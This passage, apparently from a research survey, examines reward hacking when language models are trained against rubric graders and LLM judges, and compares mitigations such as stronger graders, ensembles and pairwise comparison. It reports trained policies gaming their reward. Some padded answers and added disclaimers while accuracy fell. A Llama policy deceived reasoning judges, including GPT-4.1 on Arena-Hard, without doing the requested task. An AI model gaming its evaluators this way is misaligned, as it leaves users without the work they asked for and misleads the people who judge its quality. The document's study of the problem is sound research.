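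The runs would also have to start from similar success rates, since policies exploit flaws more readily when good answers are rare. Run C also needs a gold score, which means paying a panel to rate jokes throughout training. A researcher could avoid some of that cost by planting the same flaw in B and C, such as a bonus for one stock phrase, and timing how soon the policy exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this for health questions and instruction-following. This would measure how fast a policy finds a given flaw under each target, but not how many flaws a humor judge has of its own.

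## Checklists and stronger judges for open-ended targets

If mathematics is harder to game in large part because a rule checks the answers, then judging open-ended targets by something closer to a rule should make them harder to game too. Developers have tried this by breaking one broad opinion into a list of narrow questions, and by having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict.

### How a rubric becomes a score

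Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, use a formula that turns the marks on a rubric into a score between 0 and 1. The weight of criterion $k$ is $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the LLM judge, called the grader here, marks it as met and 0 if not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

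Criteria with positive weights describe what the answer should do, and those with negative weights describe what it should avoid. Suppose someone asks why their ankles swell on long flights, and the answer explains that fluid collects in the legs and suggests walking the aisle.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that fluid collects in the legs when people sit still | 5 | Yes | 5 |
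| Suggests both walking around and flexing the feet | 3 | No | 0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if only one leg swells | 2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends taking somebody else's prescription drugs | −4 | No | 4 |

The answer earns 9 of 14 points, or 0.64. A careless grader that counts walking as enough to meet the second criterion would raise the score to 0.86. An answer that only wished the user a pleasant flight would still get 0.29 because it recommends no drugs.

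Two doctors would probably agree on these questions more often than on whether the answer is good. But the grader may still misapply a criterion, and the rubric may omit something that matters. The Scale AI study measures these two problems separately.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in others, with the same training settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the trained model's answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

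Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They then calculated how much of this credit, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Grader | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
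| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

With the weak grader, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were false credit. Larger policies didn't help. When the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. This decline didn't show in the weak grader's own scores, which kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

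The grading errors were mostly ordinary. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to help sort 53,447 cases of false credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, like the answer that suggested walking but not flexing the feet. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something not stated in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy earned more and more credit through the same kinds of leniency.

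This is good evidence that better checking reduces gaming, and the improvement in checking didn't have to be large. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, the strong grader and the panel's models each scored about 80 on a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

The study also offers a warning sign that requires no panel. The researchers have the policy write answers with the rubric shown, then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. That probability rises as the policy learns what the criteria require. With the weak graders, it stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

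### What the checklist leaves out

Even a strong grader didn't make the rubric safe. The panel's models compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 questions. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

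| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contain. Criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those requiring correctness or forbidding something carried only 8.6%. Such an imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way the answer could be wrong, tedious or irrelevant.

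A simple calculation shows why this favors long answers. Suppose nine tenths of the weight goes to a list of facts and one tenth to the criterion "contains no errors". Each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of covering any given fact on the list and a 10% chance of being false. An answer with $m$ claims then has an expected score of

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.95^m) + 0.1 \times 0.9^m.$$

| Claims in the answer | Listed facts covered | Chance of no errors | Expected score | Expected false claims |
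|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 20 | 64% | 12% | 0.59 | 2 |
| 30 | 79% | 4% | 0.71 | 3 |

Tripling the number of claims raises the score from 0.40 to 0.71 and triples the number of false statements. The criterion against errors can't prevent this because it is worth at most a tenth of the score, and false claims after the first carry no further penalty. Longer answers score higher in this example because they have more chances to mention something on the checklist, even though the grader gives no credit for length itself.

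The trained model behaved much like this. Its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of criteria for things to include that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. As the model met more of the inclusion criteria on a question, it also tended to make more false claims, but it made more claims overall, and the share that were false hardly changed.

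These are correlations. The study did not run the obvious test, which is to train a policy on rubrics that give errors more weight. Simply penalizing length instead might push the policy toward a different flaw, as Lamparth and colleagues found with reward models.

The judges without the rubric also had their own instructions, which told them to rate conciseness and to score a response listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it penalizes the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. The same training run improved the model's scores on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers, so it isn't clear whether their preferences would match the judges' ratings or the rubric scores.

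The overall rating without the rubric fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by about 1 point with the strong grader and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 points with the strong grader and 1.7 with the weak one.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge is harder to game if it reasons before scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B to supply the gold score, from 0 to 9, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out an analysis, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's reasoning.

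Three small policies trained against the judges that answered immediately, and all three gamed them in the familiar way, with the training score climbing to or near its maximum while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

The researchers also had the gold judge write a checklist for each request, which a 14-billion-parameter judge used to score answers without reasoning. That judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from .88 to .90 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the policies still gamed it.

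Reasoning judges only appeared to solve this problem. Policies trained against them improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, according to both the training judge and the gold judge. But a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive the judges. All 100 of its outputs that the researchers inspected misled the judges about the quality of the answer and didn't do what the user had asked.

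The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are both far more capable. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against this kind of output didn't stop the deception.

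So a policy can game a gold score from an AI model even if it never trains on that score. A fall in the gold score while the proxy rises is good evidence of gaming, but a continued rise only weakly suggests that there is none. Liu and colleagues also trained some reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. When policies trained against these judges, the gold score rose and then fell as usual. This suggests that judges that had learned to reason like the gold judge may have picked up its weaknesses too, so the same outputs deceived both.

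The judges' test accuracy did not predict their policies' gold scores. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (.86 against .88), yet the policies trained with them had very different gold scores.

These results don't show that creative writing is especially easy to fake. The Llama policy won only 39.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's other set, which contains hard prompts, but it faced a different opponent there, so that figure isn't comparable with its creative writing score. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets by similar means. These outputs fooled strong judges, but a person who asked for an essay and read the answer would see immediately that the policy hadn't written one.

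The result also bears on the Scale AI study, whose panel was made up of AI models. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which may help explain why the same outputs fooled both. Mahmoud and colleagues used models from three companies in their panel, which makes a shared weakness less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Several reward models at once

Developers can also strengthen a proxy by combining several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They scored each answer either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

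$$R = \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_5) - \lambda\, \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_5)$$

With either cautious method, best-of-n showed no decline in gold score up to 12,500 samples, even when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the labels. With a plain average, the gold score declined when the labels were reversed. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline, and a small KL penalty removed the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

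An ensemble can only catch errors that its members disagree on. It should therefore help with strange answers that none of the models saw in training, but do little about a preference for length or flattery that all five learned from the same ratings. For soft targets, it probably leaves some of the most common flaws in place.

### Writing that people preferred

The best evidence that a soft target can remain useful during training comes from projects that asked people to compare the results. Three of these projects trained models to write, each using a judge that compared two texts instead of scoring one alone.

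Jia and colleagues trained a model called Writing-Zero with a judge that writes principles for the request, critiques two answers and then scores them. For each request, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm picks one at random as the opponent. Each of the others gets a reward of 1 if the judge scores it above the opponent and −1 otherwise. The opponent improves as the policy does, so the policy can't just optimize toward a fixed maximum.

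They compared this with an ordinary reward model, which was more accurate, picking the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, against 57.5% for the judge. But the policy trained on the reward model padded its answers with about seven times as much text explaining their merits, and some of its answers turned into gibberish. It still scored higher than Writing-Zero on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29). It scored lower (2.83 against 3.84) on an evaluation model that the company had found to agree well with people.

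The human test used a sister model, Writing-R1, which started from a model that could already write well. In *Rewarding Creativity*, another Alibaba project, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter story-writing model and had people compare its stories with others on 300 prompts. The table also includes the professional annotators' verdict on the model Motwani and colleagues trained. The remaining comparisons in the first five rows were ties.

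| Trained model | Compared with | Trained model better | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | Same model before this training | 28% | 8% |
| Writing-R1 | Version trained on an ordinary reward model | 17% | 11% |
| Li and colleagues | Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 17.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Version trained on an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 20.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 25.4% |
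| Motwani and colleagues | Same model before training | 70.5% | 29.5% |

In all three projects, people preferred the trained model to the one it started from. Training on an automated judge of writing can therefore produce real improvement, and these models did not just learn to fool the judge, as the Llama policy did with GPT-4.1.

It is less certain that the better judge caused the improvement. Writing-R1 beat the version trained on a reward model in 28 comparisons and lost in 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence. Their judge reasons about plot, character and originality before choosing, and it agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs. An ordinary reward model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, little better than guessing. When they trained two story-writing models that differed only in which of these supplied the reward,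 people preferred the one trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. Here, unlike in the Writing-Zero experiment, training on the more accurate judge produced the better model, but the reward model used for comparison was very weak.

### A checklist that keeps changing

Motwani and colleagues changed the rubric during training. Their judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares two stories on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is coherent. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

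They chose 100 steps after training models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to change the target before the policy begins to exploit it.

Their analysis shows when such training can work. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between two stories by the same policy, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the better one. Keeping the judge's choice raises average quality by

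$$\mathbb{E}|\Delta| \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\right]}{\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}.$$

The first factor measures how much the stories vary in quality, and the second measures the judge's skill beyond guessing. If two stories differ by an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 70% of the time, which is 0.2 above chance, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A small training step on the same comparisons improves the policy in proportion to this gain. Progress stops if the stories become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the policy starts writing worse stories that the judge prefers, the second factor turns negative and training makes the stories worse.

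The same analysis favors asking about one criterion at a time. An overall verdict based on 13 equally weighted criteria provides only about 1/169 as much information about any one of them as a direct comparison on that criterion would.

Motwani and colleagues then tested the parts of their method separately. They used GPT-5.2 to compare the stories with the untrained model's, and HealthBench to measure how the same approach affected health answers.

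| Training method | Win rate in fiction | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each answer scored alone | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Changing rubric, each answer scored alone | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Changing rubric, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For fiction, most of the benefit came from comparing stories in pairs, and changing the rubric without these comparisons didn't help. For health answers, changing the rubric alone brought nearly the full improvement. The paper attributes this difference to health criteria being easier to check. A judge can tell fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so scoring each answer alone works well. It is harder to judge whether a story has a clear plot without another story to compare it with.

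This fits the idea that checkability matters, and it suggests that a developer with an open-ended target should rely more on comparisons than on a longer checklist. But the professional readers compared the finished model only with the untrained one. The evidence for an advantage over a fixed rubric comes only from AI judges, and a panel of readers would have to confirm it.
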